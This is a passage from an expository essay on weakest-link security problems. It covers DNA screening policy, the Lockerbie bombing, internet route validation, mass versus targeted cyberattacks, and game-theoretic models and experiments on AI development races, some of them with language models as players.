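US law still leaves a large gap in screening. In 2025 the Trump administration set aside a Biden-era screening framework and promised a stronger one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, assessed the policy that followed in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It describes the policy as a workable system for federally funded science, but says Congress would have to extend it to everyone else. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require federal agencies to act on screening, and August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan have a narrower bill in the House. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

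The American technical standard is also changing. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from 13 October 2026 it was to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. This matters because AI tools may increasingly be able to design harmful sequences that do not occur in nature. But on 2 October the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on how to apply the standard. The lack of guidance could be a problem, as the Vienna experiment suggests, because an uncertain threshold there undid most of the benefit of pledges.

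Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. Hopkins discusses both efforts and one in New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread without a treaty. If suppliers had to screen to sell in the United States, many foreign companies would do so to keep their American customers. This resembles the exclusion of low contributors in Maastricht, but it protects careful actors less well, because a company shut out of the American market can still sell to a dangerous buyer elsewhere.

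About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. The country has had a general Biosecurity Law since 2021, but according to ChinaTalk, neither Beijing nor Washington has fully adopted a screening requirement. ChinaTalk recommends that the two governments discuss such a requirement in their talks on AI, because screening is narrow and fairly easy to verify, and neither side has a strong reason to oppose it. If that is right, agreement between governments may be closer to a true coordination problem than screening is for the companies.

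### Why high coverage can mislead

Suppose the world has 40 suppliers and each screens properly with probability 0.95. On average 38 of them do, and a survey would report coverage of 95 per cent. But if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 40 screen properly is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

If each supplier is 99 per cent reliable, the chance is 67 per cent, and raising it to 90 per cent would require each supplier to be 99.7 per cent reliable. Measuring coverage by market share can mislead even more, because a supplier with a tiny share of sales can still fill a dangerous order.

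In practice the suppliers' failures are not independent. If all 40 used the same software, and it had a 5 per cent chance of missing a particular sequence, there would be a 95 per cent chance that all 40 caught it. Shared software stops the occasional careless supplier from missing what the others catch, but when it fails, they all miss the sequence. The assumption of independence also fails when suppliers deliberately neglect screening. If two companies never screen, the chance that all 40 do is zero, however careful the other 38 are.

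A test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that shared weaknesses are a real concern. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered genetic material from a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had sent it. If each supplier had independently caught such orders 95 per cent of the time, about two would have sent it. The test covered only one kind of order at one time, so it doesn't show how often suppliers fail in general. But it shows that a company can screen its orders and still miss a dangerous one, so the number of companies that screen is a poor measure of protection.

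Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set separate goals for coverage and effectiveness in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. By 2030 they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those did so effectively, 28 per cent of all suppliers would still fill a dangerous order.

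Under a strict weakest-link rule, this would be no better than having no screening at all. Monrad and colleagues add a further goal, however, that makes partial coverage more useful: a dangerous buyer should not be able to tell which suppliers are lax. Such a buyer has to try suppliers at random and risks exposure with each refusal. Let $s$ be the share of suppliers that would fill the order, and $r$ the chance that a refusal leads to the authorities stopping the buyer. If the buyer keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

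$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)r}.$$

With $s = 0.28$, a buyer who faces no consequences for a refusal is certain to succeed eventually. The chance of success falls to 44 per cent if half of all refusals lead to the buyer's arrest, and to 28 per cent if all do. Reporting a suspicious order therefore does much more good than just refusing it, because one supplier's report can make up for another's lapse. But reporting doesn't help if the buyer already knows which supplier will fill the order.

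### Benchtop machines and later safeguards

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. If each laboratory were responsible for its own screening, the number of organisations that must screen could grow from the 40 suppliers in the example to thousands, and the chance that all of them screened properly would be close to zero. Manufacturers can prevent this by building screening into the machine and checking who buys it. The weakest link would then be the least careful manufacturer, as long as users cannot switch the screening off. The coverage goal set by Monrad and colleagues includes companies that provide these machines.

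A lapse in screening also does not lead directly to disaster, because a buyer still needs skill, equipment and time to make anything dangerous from the DNA. If these obstacles stopped nine in ten people who obtained the DNA, only one lapse in ten would lead to harm. The least careful supplier sets the level of protection among suppliers, but successive safeguards follow the best-shot rule, because only one of them has to work to stop an attack. ChinaTalk expects AI to make dangerous pathogens easier to design. Attackers would then need less skill, and protection would depend more on the remaining physical steps, including the purchase of DNA.

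## Field evidence: aviation and computer security

The airline model of interdependent security is based on the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 from London to New York. On 21 December 1988, a bomb in a suitcase destroyed the plane over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. Heal, Kearns and colleagues (2009), in *Interdependent Security in Interconnected Networks*, write that terrorists checked the suitcase in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. Baggage handlers moved it to a Pan Am feeder flight at Frankfurt and then to Flight 103 at Heathrow. Neither airport inspected it, because each assumed that the airport of origin had done so.

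### Pan Am's own lapse

The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which examined the disaster for the US government, found that Pan Am had stopped using a defence against other airlines' bags. Under US rules at high-risk airports, an airline could carry a bag without its owner only if staff had opened and searched it. Enforcing this rule could delay flights while workers removed the bag of someone who had missed a connection. By April 1988, Pan Am had stopped matching transfer bags to passengers at Frankfurt and Heathrow and was X-raying them instead. Pan Am said that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved this orally, but the FAA official concerned denied it.

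A suitcase from Malta would therefore probably have been X-rayed at Frankfurt, contrary to Heal and colleagues' account, but airport X-rays could not reliably detect Semtex, the explosive in the bomb. Records suggested that the flight might have carried one transfer bag whose owner was not on board, and matching bags to passengers could have kept such a bag off the plane. The Commission's findings suggest that matching, which is cheaper than inspecting every transferred item, might have been enough, although *In a networked world, no longer controlling our own destinies* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2010) claims that Pan Am could have prevented the disaster only through such inspection. If the suitcase did come from Malta, lapses by both Pan Am and another airline contributed to the disaster.

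Investigators have disagreed about the suitcase's route. American RadioWorks quotes an October 1989 FBI memo that called it "misleading" to infer from Frankfurt's records that any bag had moved from the Air Malta flight to the Pan Am one. A rival theory is that someone planted the bomb at Heathrow, where there had been a security breach the night before. According to The Lockerbie Case (2015), a blog about the bombing, an appeal court heard evidence of the breach but decided that this evidence would probably not have changed the trial court's conclusion that the bomb came from Malta. KSL's *Lockerbie bombing trial postponed by US judge days before start* reported in August 2026 that US prosecutors still say the bomb came from Malta. The trial of the alleged bomb-maker may begin in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US trial of alleged Lockerbie bomb-maker may begin in January*.

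If the bomb entered at Heathrow, better screening in Malta would have made no difference. The lapse would have been at the airport Flight 103 left from, so the bombing would be a poor example of one airline passing risk to another.

### How aviation built a floor

After the bombing, the FAA required every bag on an international flight to belong to somebody on board. An airline that follows this rule gains some protection even if its partners are careless. But foreign governments had not set equally strict rules for their own airlines, and the Commission considered the international standards weak.

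The Commission also found that the FAA had not enforced its existing rules. An FAA inspector visited Pan Am's Frankfurt operation two months before the bombing and wrote that only "the tenuous threads of luck" and hard work held the system together, but cited no violations. In May 1989 another inspection found four other US airlines at Frankfurt to be good and Pan Am "totally unsatisfactory". The problems continued until September, when the head of the FAA met Pan Am's chief executive. Pan Am then fixed them within a week, so it had evidently been able to meet the standard all along.

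A minimum standard also has to require something that works. The FAA planned to make US airlines install 150 explosive detectors at 40 airports, at a cost of about $175 million. The Pan Am bomb probably weighed no more than half the minimum these machines could reliably detect. Even if every airline had installed them, all would still have been exposed to a bomb of that size. The Commission recommended waiting for better technology.

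After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a broader requirement that all checked bags be screened for explosives by the end of 2002. That year, Kunreuther, Heal and Peter Orszag suggested that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, could also tell its members to refuse transfer bags from airlines that did not meet its security rules. These refusals would work like those in the Maastricht experiment.

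Governments can do the same with whole flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets security standards and has audited its member states since 2002. It cannot close an airport, but a country can refuse flights from one. US law requires officials to assess foreign airports that serve the United States, and lets the government restrict or stop flights from any that do not correct serious weaknesses. Audits help governments identify weak airports, and the threat of losing flights gives those airports a reason to improve. Refusing flights also protects a country better than excluding a DNA supplier does, because a bag from the refused airport can no longer arrive directly. It can still arrive through a third country if the airport there does not check it.

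Some airports may be unable to afford the required standard. In 2010, plotters sent bombs as air freight from an airport in Yemen, but the plot failed. In response, Heal and Kunreuther proposed that rich countries give poorer ones money earmarked for security.

### False routes on the internet

Computer networks allow a more precise test of whether one careless party can undo everyone else's work. The internet consists of about 77,600 separately run networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can deliver traffic to. For a long time, network operators accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. Its provider passed the announcement on, and for about two hours YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan.

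*Route validation* defends against such announcements but requires two groups to act. Address holders sign public records of which networks may announce their addresses, and networks filter out announcements that conflict with these records. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* reports that signed records covered 70 per cent of routes in October 2026, up from 54 per cent a year earlier. Filtering is less common. APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, put it at 26.6 per cent worldwide in early 2026, 61.3 per cent in the registry region that includes the United States, and 13.2 per cent in its own region.

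A few large organisations can change these averages considerably. IPinfo's *RPKI by Country* (2026) shows that the share of China's addresses with valid records rose from 3.7 to 83.0 per cent in a year. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* attributes much of that growth to a handful of very large records. The US Department of Defense holds 26 per cent of the world's unprotected addresses.

### The minimum, the average or the largest networks?

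Two simulations show how much protection partial filtering gives. Gilad, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Are We There Yet?*, used a 2016 map of the internet to simulate attacks and varied which large providers filtered. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, used a March 2025 map and the 7,275 networks, about 9 per cent of the total, that at least one survey had found to be filtering. An attacker can falsely claim a whole block of addresses or only part of one. The partial claim is harder to stop because networks prefer the more specific route. The table shows how often an attack diverts traffic.

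| Simulation | Networks that filter | Claim to a whole block | Claim to part of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilad and colleagues | 100 of the 400 largest providers, at random | About 40% | About 90% |
| Gilad and colleagues | The 100 largest providers | Under 5% | About 22% |
| Chen and colleagues | None | 35.4% | 98.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | The 7,275 found in 2025 | 10.8% | 56.0% |

Filtering by fewer than a tenth of the 77,600 networks prevents a large share of attacks, whereas filtering would achieve nothing until every network did it if the lowest effort decided the outcome. Average effort is also a poor guide, because results differ even when the same number of networks filter. In Gilad and colleagues' simulation, partial claims succeed about four times as often when 100 networks chosen at random from the top 400 filter as when the top 100 do. The largest networks matter most because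 so much traffic passes through them. In Sandler's terms, this is a weighted sum rather than a weakest-link problem.

Gilad and colleagues also found that a network outside the core gains little from its own filtering, because its safety depends mainly on the large providers. If all the smaller networks filtered but the large ones did no better than in 2016, about 60 per cent of partial claims would still succeed. Most small networks therefore have little private reason to filter, whatever the others do, so assuring them that others will filter would not help much. Persuading or requiring the biggest providers to filter would help far more.

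A network that discards a false route can still lose traffic to the attacker if it sends that traffic through a neighbour that has accepted the route. Its own records will look normal. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, 14.1 per cent of partial claims succeed this way, a quarter of all the successes. They say that this risk arises solely from partial filtering, but also that the same attacks would work if nobody filtered. Partial filtering thus reduces the total number of attacks that succeed but makes some harder to notice.

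Measurements of real traffic routes also suggest that filtering by large networks matters most. Between January 2022 and April 2024, the average number of monitoring points from which a given invalid route was visible fell from 82.5 to 62.5. Madory and Snijders (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, attribute the limited spread of such routes mainly to the biggest backbone carriers, all but one of which were by then rejecting them. In IPinfo's figures for 2026, a typical valid route is visible from 596 monitoring points and a typical invalid one from only two. But this comparison probably overstates the effect of filtering, because some invalid routes are local mistakes that would not have travelled far anyway.

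In June 2026, India ordered a block on the messaging service Telegram, and an Indian carrier, Rcom, carried it out by announcing Telegram's addresses as its own. The false routes leaked abroad, as false routes for YouTube had in 2008. This time, Telegram had signed records and most international carriers filtered, which contained most of the harm. Madory (2026), in *When Local Blocks Go Global*, found that only 1.6 per cent of monitoring points saw one of the main false routes, though some users outside India lost service. Madory adds that the leak would have stayed inside India if Rcom's provider and two other Indian networks had filtered too.

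### How adoption got going

Route validation still posed a coordination problem between the holders who sign records and the networks that filter, because neither step brings much protection unless the other is widely adopted. In 2016, Gilad and colleagues found that records covered only 6.5 per cent of routes, and they could identify only nine of the 100 largest providers that filtered.

Operators also had a reason to distrust the system, because about 8 per cent of the routes with records appeared invalid, mostly through honest errors. A network that filtered would have lost contact with thousands of legitimate destinations. In a survey of over 100 practitioners, this risk was the most common reason for not filtering. Twenty organisations had caused half of the errors, so correcting their records would have made filtering much safer for everyone. Gilad and colleagues recommended concentrating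 on these organisations and on the largest providers. Signing later grew after most of the backbone carriers had begun to filter. This resembles tipping, although falling error rates and government policy may also have contributed.

### One setting, many victims

In 2026, attackers exploited a weakness in one of these records to reach a software company's customers. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports the security firm Curator's account of the case. The company, Softaculous, which makes a program for managing virtual servers called Virtualizor, kept its update server on addresses belonging to the hosting company Hetzner. The signed record for those addresses was so permissive that a false route counted as valid. The attackers diverted some of Softaculous's traffic and sent a malicious update to some of its customers.

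The customers may never have dealt with Hetzner or had any reason to check its address records. They trusted Softaculous for updates, and Softaculous depended on Hetzner's addresses, so a weak setting at the hosting company exposed businesses two steps away. The risk ran in one direction, as in the chains of the Sydney experiment, but the customers could not easily tell whether the companies they depended on had been careful.

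Gilad and colleagues had warned about permissive records nine years earlier. Almost 30 per cent of the routes with records in 2016 had this weakness, which filtering cannot correct even if every network filters. An adoption rate that counts these records as protection is therefore too high.

Curator's figures suggest that route validation is nevertheless working. The number of networks responsible for false claims to addresses fell by 38.2 per cent in a year, while the number responsible for route leaks, which these records do not prevent, fell by only 6.4 per cent. Curator sells security services, but the difference between the two falls is more informative than the fall in false claims alone, because a general improvement in network management should have reduced both similarly.

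### Why most careless users escape harm

Most people neglect some basic security measure, yet few of them suffer a serious attack in any given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that the weakest-link rule cannot explain this. An attacker who targets millions of people needs the whole campaign to make a profit, and many attacks that would work on some of those people cost too much to try on all of them.

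One of their examples is a bank customer who uses a dog's name as a password. Suppose it costs an attacker 50 cents to find out the name of a person's dog, and that for one person in 10,000 the name opens an account holding $1,000. Attacking a million people would cost $500,000 and bring in $100,000, so the attacker gives up and the 100 people with bad passwords stay safe.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that a mass attacker faces the sum of everyone's efforts rather than the weakest link. In their example, if 1,000 people had weak passwords, the attack would bring in $1 million and be worth trying. Password security is then a public goods problem, because each person who chooses a better password makes the attack a little less profitable and so slightly protects everyone else.

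The argument is convincing for mass crime, but an attacker with one target in mind does not need to profit from the average person. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that attacks requiring separate work on each victim make sense only against people whose value is visibly well above average. An attacker who expects to gain a million dollars from one company can justify trying many ways in, so the company's weakest point may decide the outcome. The Pan Am bombers did not need a financial return. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate where security must be very high, and objects only to applying that standard to two billion ordinary users.

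Supply chains blur this distinction. Many of Virtualizor's customers may have been too unimportant to justify an attack of their own, but the attackers could reach many at once through a single supplier's update, which spread their costs as a mass attack does. Florêncio and Herley's argument is therefore less reassuring for a company whose suppliers are valuable targets. It would also be weaker if software let attackers research each victim with little effort.

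### Making lapses survivable

A group that cannot make every member careful may still be able to limit the damage from one lapse. *Layered defence* puts several safeguards in an attacker's way. If each of three independent checks misses one bomb in ten, only one bomb in a thousand gets past all three. Such checks follow the best-shot rule, as do the obstacles that remain after a lapse in DNA screening.

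Checks back one another up only if they cover the same danger in different ways. The President's Commission named three measures that might have saved Flight 103, which were matching bags to passengers, securing baggage containers and screening passengers more strictly. Matching could have stopped an unaccompanied suitcase from Malta at Frankfurt, but not one slipped into an open container at Heathrow. Secured containers could have stopped only the second. These measures would therefore have closed different routes more than they backed one another up. Repeating an X-ray at every airport would also have added little protection against an explosive that X-rays could not reliably detect.

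People may also take less care because they know other layers exist, as the airports did in Heal and colleagues' account. This is the usual free-rider problem under the best-shot rule. An airline can reduce it by making each team responsible for its own check, whatever the others have done.

*Segmentation* divides a network so that trouble in one part cannot easily spread to the rest. In the earlier example of a virus that could spread among 50 computers, an owner who expected nobody else to take care would pay only about 1 for protection. If engineers split the network into ten isolated groups of five, the same owner would pay up to $200 \times 0.9^4$, or about 131, because each owner would depend on four others instead of 49. Segmentation therefore limits the damage from a lapse and also gives owners more reason to protect their own computers.

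Backups let a victim recover, but they can also weaken the incentive to prevent infections. Suppose a backup cuts the loss from an infection from 1,000 to 100. If the direct risk of infection is 20 per cent, the most the owner would pay to prevent it falls from 200 to 20, even though an infected machine could still pass the virus to people without backups. A network that relies on backups may therefore still need a safety floor for the precautions that protect others. Backups also cannot undo the theft of data or the loss of a plane.

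Designers can also make a common mistake harmless. Schneier's *Security Design* discusses studies in which researchers leave memory sticks around an organisation and count how many people plug them in. If each of 1,000 employees has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the sticks alone, the chance that nobody plugs one in is about 1 in 23,000. More training would improve those odds, but Schneier blames the design of the computers, which ran software from a stick automatically. Disabling that feature prevents the infection even if somebody plugs a stick in, so the organisation no longer depends on its least careful employee.

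## AI races: models and experiments

An AI developer that slows down to work on safety may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. If the rival's system then causes a disaster, the careful developer suffers too. This resembles a weakest-link problem in that everyone seems to be only as safe as the least careful developer. But a race also has a prize, and a developer may want it enough to cut corners even if it is sure that its rivals will not, in which case reassurance would not help. Models and experiments differ on whether developers have this incentive, so they do not all describe the same problem.

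*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. In equilibrium, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, when they know more about one another's capabilities. This is not a weakest-link game, because the first AI decides the outcome, so a careless team that loses the race does no harm, and because a team may gain by skimping even when all the others are careful.

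### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1. Its capability $A_i$ is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold $X$, which stands for what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. A firm at full speed therefore outruns it. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold:

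$$D = \max(A_1, A_2) - X.$$

There is no risk while $D$ is zero or less. Above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate $\lambda$ that may grow with $D$, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0,$$

so a firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more if they advance together.

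Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 8 per cent and lowers its rival's by 4 per cent. The firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, safety advances at half the speed of full-speed development, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms start exactly at the threshold. Each can *race*, developing at full speed, or *pace*, advancing only as fast as safety does. The table shows what a firm's future profits are worth, in multiples of its initial annual profit, if each firm chooses one speed and can never change it.

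| Annual risk above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Race while the other paces | Pace while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 6.7 |

At a risk of 1 per cent, each firm does better to race whatever the other does, and both are better off if both race than if both pace. At 3 per cent, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because each still does better to race whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both paced. The payoffs meet the earlier test for a weakest-link problem only at 5 per cent. A firm should then pace if it is more than about 64 per cent sure that its rival will too.

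### When firms can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe each other and change speed at any time, which alters the results. If the risk above the threshold is constant, pacing can be an equilibrium when

$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha - \beta),$$

and racing in every situation is an equilibrium when

$$\lambda \leq (1-g)\alpha.$$

In the example, these limits are 2 and 4 per cent a year. If the risk grows with distance, the same conditions apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make a race just as valuable to the firms.

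The lower limit comes from comparing a joint race with joint restraint. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each firm's profit growth falls from 4 to 2 per cent a year, which is not worthwhile for them if the risk they avoid is below 2 per cent. Threats can't keep a firm pacing in that case, because a firm that starts level and races is never behind and so always earns at least as much as it would if both raced.

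The upper limit concerns a firm that is ahead. If it slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing, it gives up four points of growth. When the risk is above 4 per cent, the firm does better to accept that loss until the rival catches up, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. Once the firms are level, slowing down alone protects nobody, because the rival takes the lead.

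When the risk is between 2 and 4 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. This resembles the minimum-effort game, except that pacing depends on how the rival would react. On Anarchia, an owner who builds a low dike floods their own land even if the neighbours never react. At a risk of 3 per cent, a firm would gain by speeding up if its rival kept pacing. It holds back only because it expects the rival to speed up too, which would leave it with 11.1 instead of 14.3. The firms therefore need to be able to watch each other as well as expect restraint.

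When safety advances faster, firms give up less by holding back. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 1 and 2 per cent, so a risk of 3 per cent would rule out the racing equilibrium. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk rises in proportion to $D$, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

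All these limits are based only on the firms' lost profits. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, racing is best for both firms, although everyone else might find that chance of a catastrophe unacceptable. Firms that also cared about the harm to others would hold back at lower levels of risk.

### The follower and the hidden model

A firm that is behind adds no risk by developing quickly until it catches up. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races while the leader decides when to wait. If the follower is one year of full-speed work behind and the leader advances at half speed, the follower catches up in two years, and both then pace. Making every developer slow down at once would therefore restrain some that do not yet increase the danger. This also affects how well the weakest-link rule fits, because the level of danger depends on the firm that has held back least in total, which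 may not be the firm currently moving fastest.

A leader will not always pause. If safety is far behind, a pause means a long period without growth, during which existing capabilities remain dangerous. The leader may then prefer to race forever, or to extend its lead first and pause later.

Waiting is also riskier for a firm that can't see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh analyse a version in which a firm deploys a new model after a fixed lag, and the model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only then. A firm can race in secret during the lag and keep the resulting lead even after its rival responds. In the example with a risk of 3 per cent, pacing can survive any lag up to about eight years. At 2.1 per cent, just above the lower limit, it can survive a lag of at most about eight months. AI firms may grow far faster than this example assumes. If every annual rate were ten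 times as high, these maximum lags would fall to about ten months and about three weeks respectively.

At risks above the upper limit, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag is, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out. But if there is any lag at all, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. A very dangerous race between firms with hidden capabilities is therefore the version closest to a minimum-effort game. Each firm wants to hold back if the other does, but cannot immediately see whether the other is holding back.

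Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal work, such as METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the lag. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can increase danger, because the teams in their model choose once and cannot react later. Such a team can use what it learns about its rivals to judge how much safety to sacrifice, but not to deter them from cutting corners.

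### People in an idealised race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in a simple race. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The cells give a player's earnings from a single round.

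| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so the average was nine. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

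Unsafe always earns more within a round, and it can earn more over the whole race. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. A player who switches to Unsafe once wins the race with 110.4 points if there is no setback. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so this player earns 99.4 points on average. A player therefore has a strong reason to choose Unsafe against a rival who chooses Safe. A setback also affects only the player who took the risk, so no player's safety depends on another's caution. For both reasons, this is not a minimum-effort game.

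Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the share was 56 per cent at both levels. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the share was 64 per cent, but the comparison with the higher levels is weak because the researchers added the 10 per cent condition later and its participants differed from the rest. For example, 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition. A test of willingness to gamble did not predict people's choices.

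The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In a regression the researchers had planned in advance, this link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. If people do copy each other, a race could escalate from a single unsafe choice, but copying could also support restraint, much as Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace themselves because they expect a response.

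The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis excludes players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, with those who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. Choosing Unsafe also moves a player into the lead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from a player's existing tendency to choose Unsafe.

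Every participant had a rival and the same incentive to win, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. People might have chosen Unsafe often even if they had been developing a technology alone.

### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the race with language models as the players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table shows how often the human participants and six of the seven models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

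| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but similar averages can come from different sequences of choices. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. A simulation that used one of these models in place of people could therefore get the average right but miss most of the variety, including the unusual players who can decide the outcome in a weakest-link problem.

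Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive was willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to behaviour in the race. The effect of the descriptions shows that models follow the role they are given, which is different from having a stable attitude to risk.

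Falling behind had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players and no description of an executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when last and 20 per cent when leading or tied for the lead. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suspect this was because frequent Unsafe choices had put those players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about equally often in every position. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model, but the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of group size.

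It is also unclear how well language models understand such a game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. When the researchers gave it the relevant calculations for each round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game had not changed. Some choices that look strategic in these experiments may therefore result from arithmetic errors.

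### Language models in a true minimum-effort game

The race experiments don't show how language models behave when their payoffs depend on the lowest effort. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* tested this in April 2026 with 41 openly available models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each of five rounds, ten copies of a model each chose an effort from 0 to 10, and each copy earned twice the group's lowest effort minus its own. If the others decide independently, choosing 10 instead of 0 is worthwhile only when each of them is at least 93 per cent likely to choose 10.

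Human groups of this size often fail to coordinate under similar conditions, but the models did well. In 64 per cent of cases, effort was in the fifth of the range closest to the best outcome. Some small models, such as Qwen3-4B, averaged efforts of 9.9 or more, while several larger ones averaged between 6.1 and 9.5.

The small models seem to have chosen large numbers whether or not the game rewarded them, so their high effort does not necessarily mean that they trusted the other players. In another game, where everyone does best by leaving a shared resource alone, they took nearly as much as they could. In a third, where an average contribution of 1.25 per round was enough to prevent a loss, they gave between 8.7 and 9.8. The larger models adjusted their choices more to each game.

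The players were copies of one model and so likely to reason alike, which made high effort less risky for them than for competing developers. A team with agents from several companies might find the same game harder. The study also measured average effort instead of the minimum, so a group can score high even if it failed because of one player.

The researchers then gave the same models a more realistic task. Four teams of two or three agents analysed a dataset in turn and wrote a scientific report, drawing on a shared budget. The study covered 17,388 runs, and another language model graded the reports from 0 to 1. The table shows how the grades changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's effort in the minimum-effort game, after adjusting for the model's size and its scores on several ability tests.

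| Grade | Change with higher effort |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.019 |
| Quality | −0.039 |
| Completeness | −0.096 |

Models that made more effort in the game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but also worse and less complete ones. The link with completeness becomes much weaker, and statistically uncertain, when the researchers measure behaviour in the games before looking at the reports. All the associations rest on differences between 41 models, but the analysis treats thousands of runs with those models as separate evidence, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

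A game in which success depended on the product of the players' contributions predicted report scores more consistently than the minimum-effort game did. Players had to draw on a shared pool to improve their own work, but drawing too much reduced what every team could produce. Models that drew more wrote reports that scored lower on all three measures. The game may have been a better predictor because, like the reporting task, it combined dependence on every member with competition for a limited budget.

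### From games to real developers

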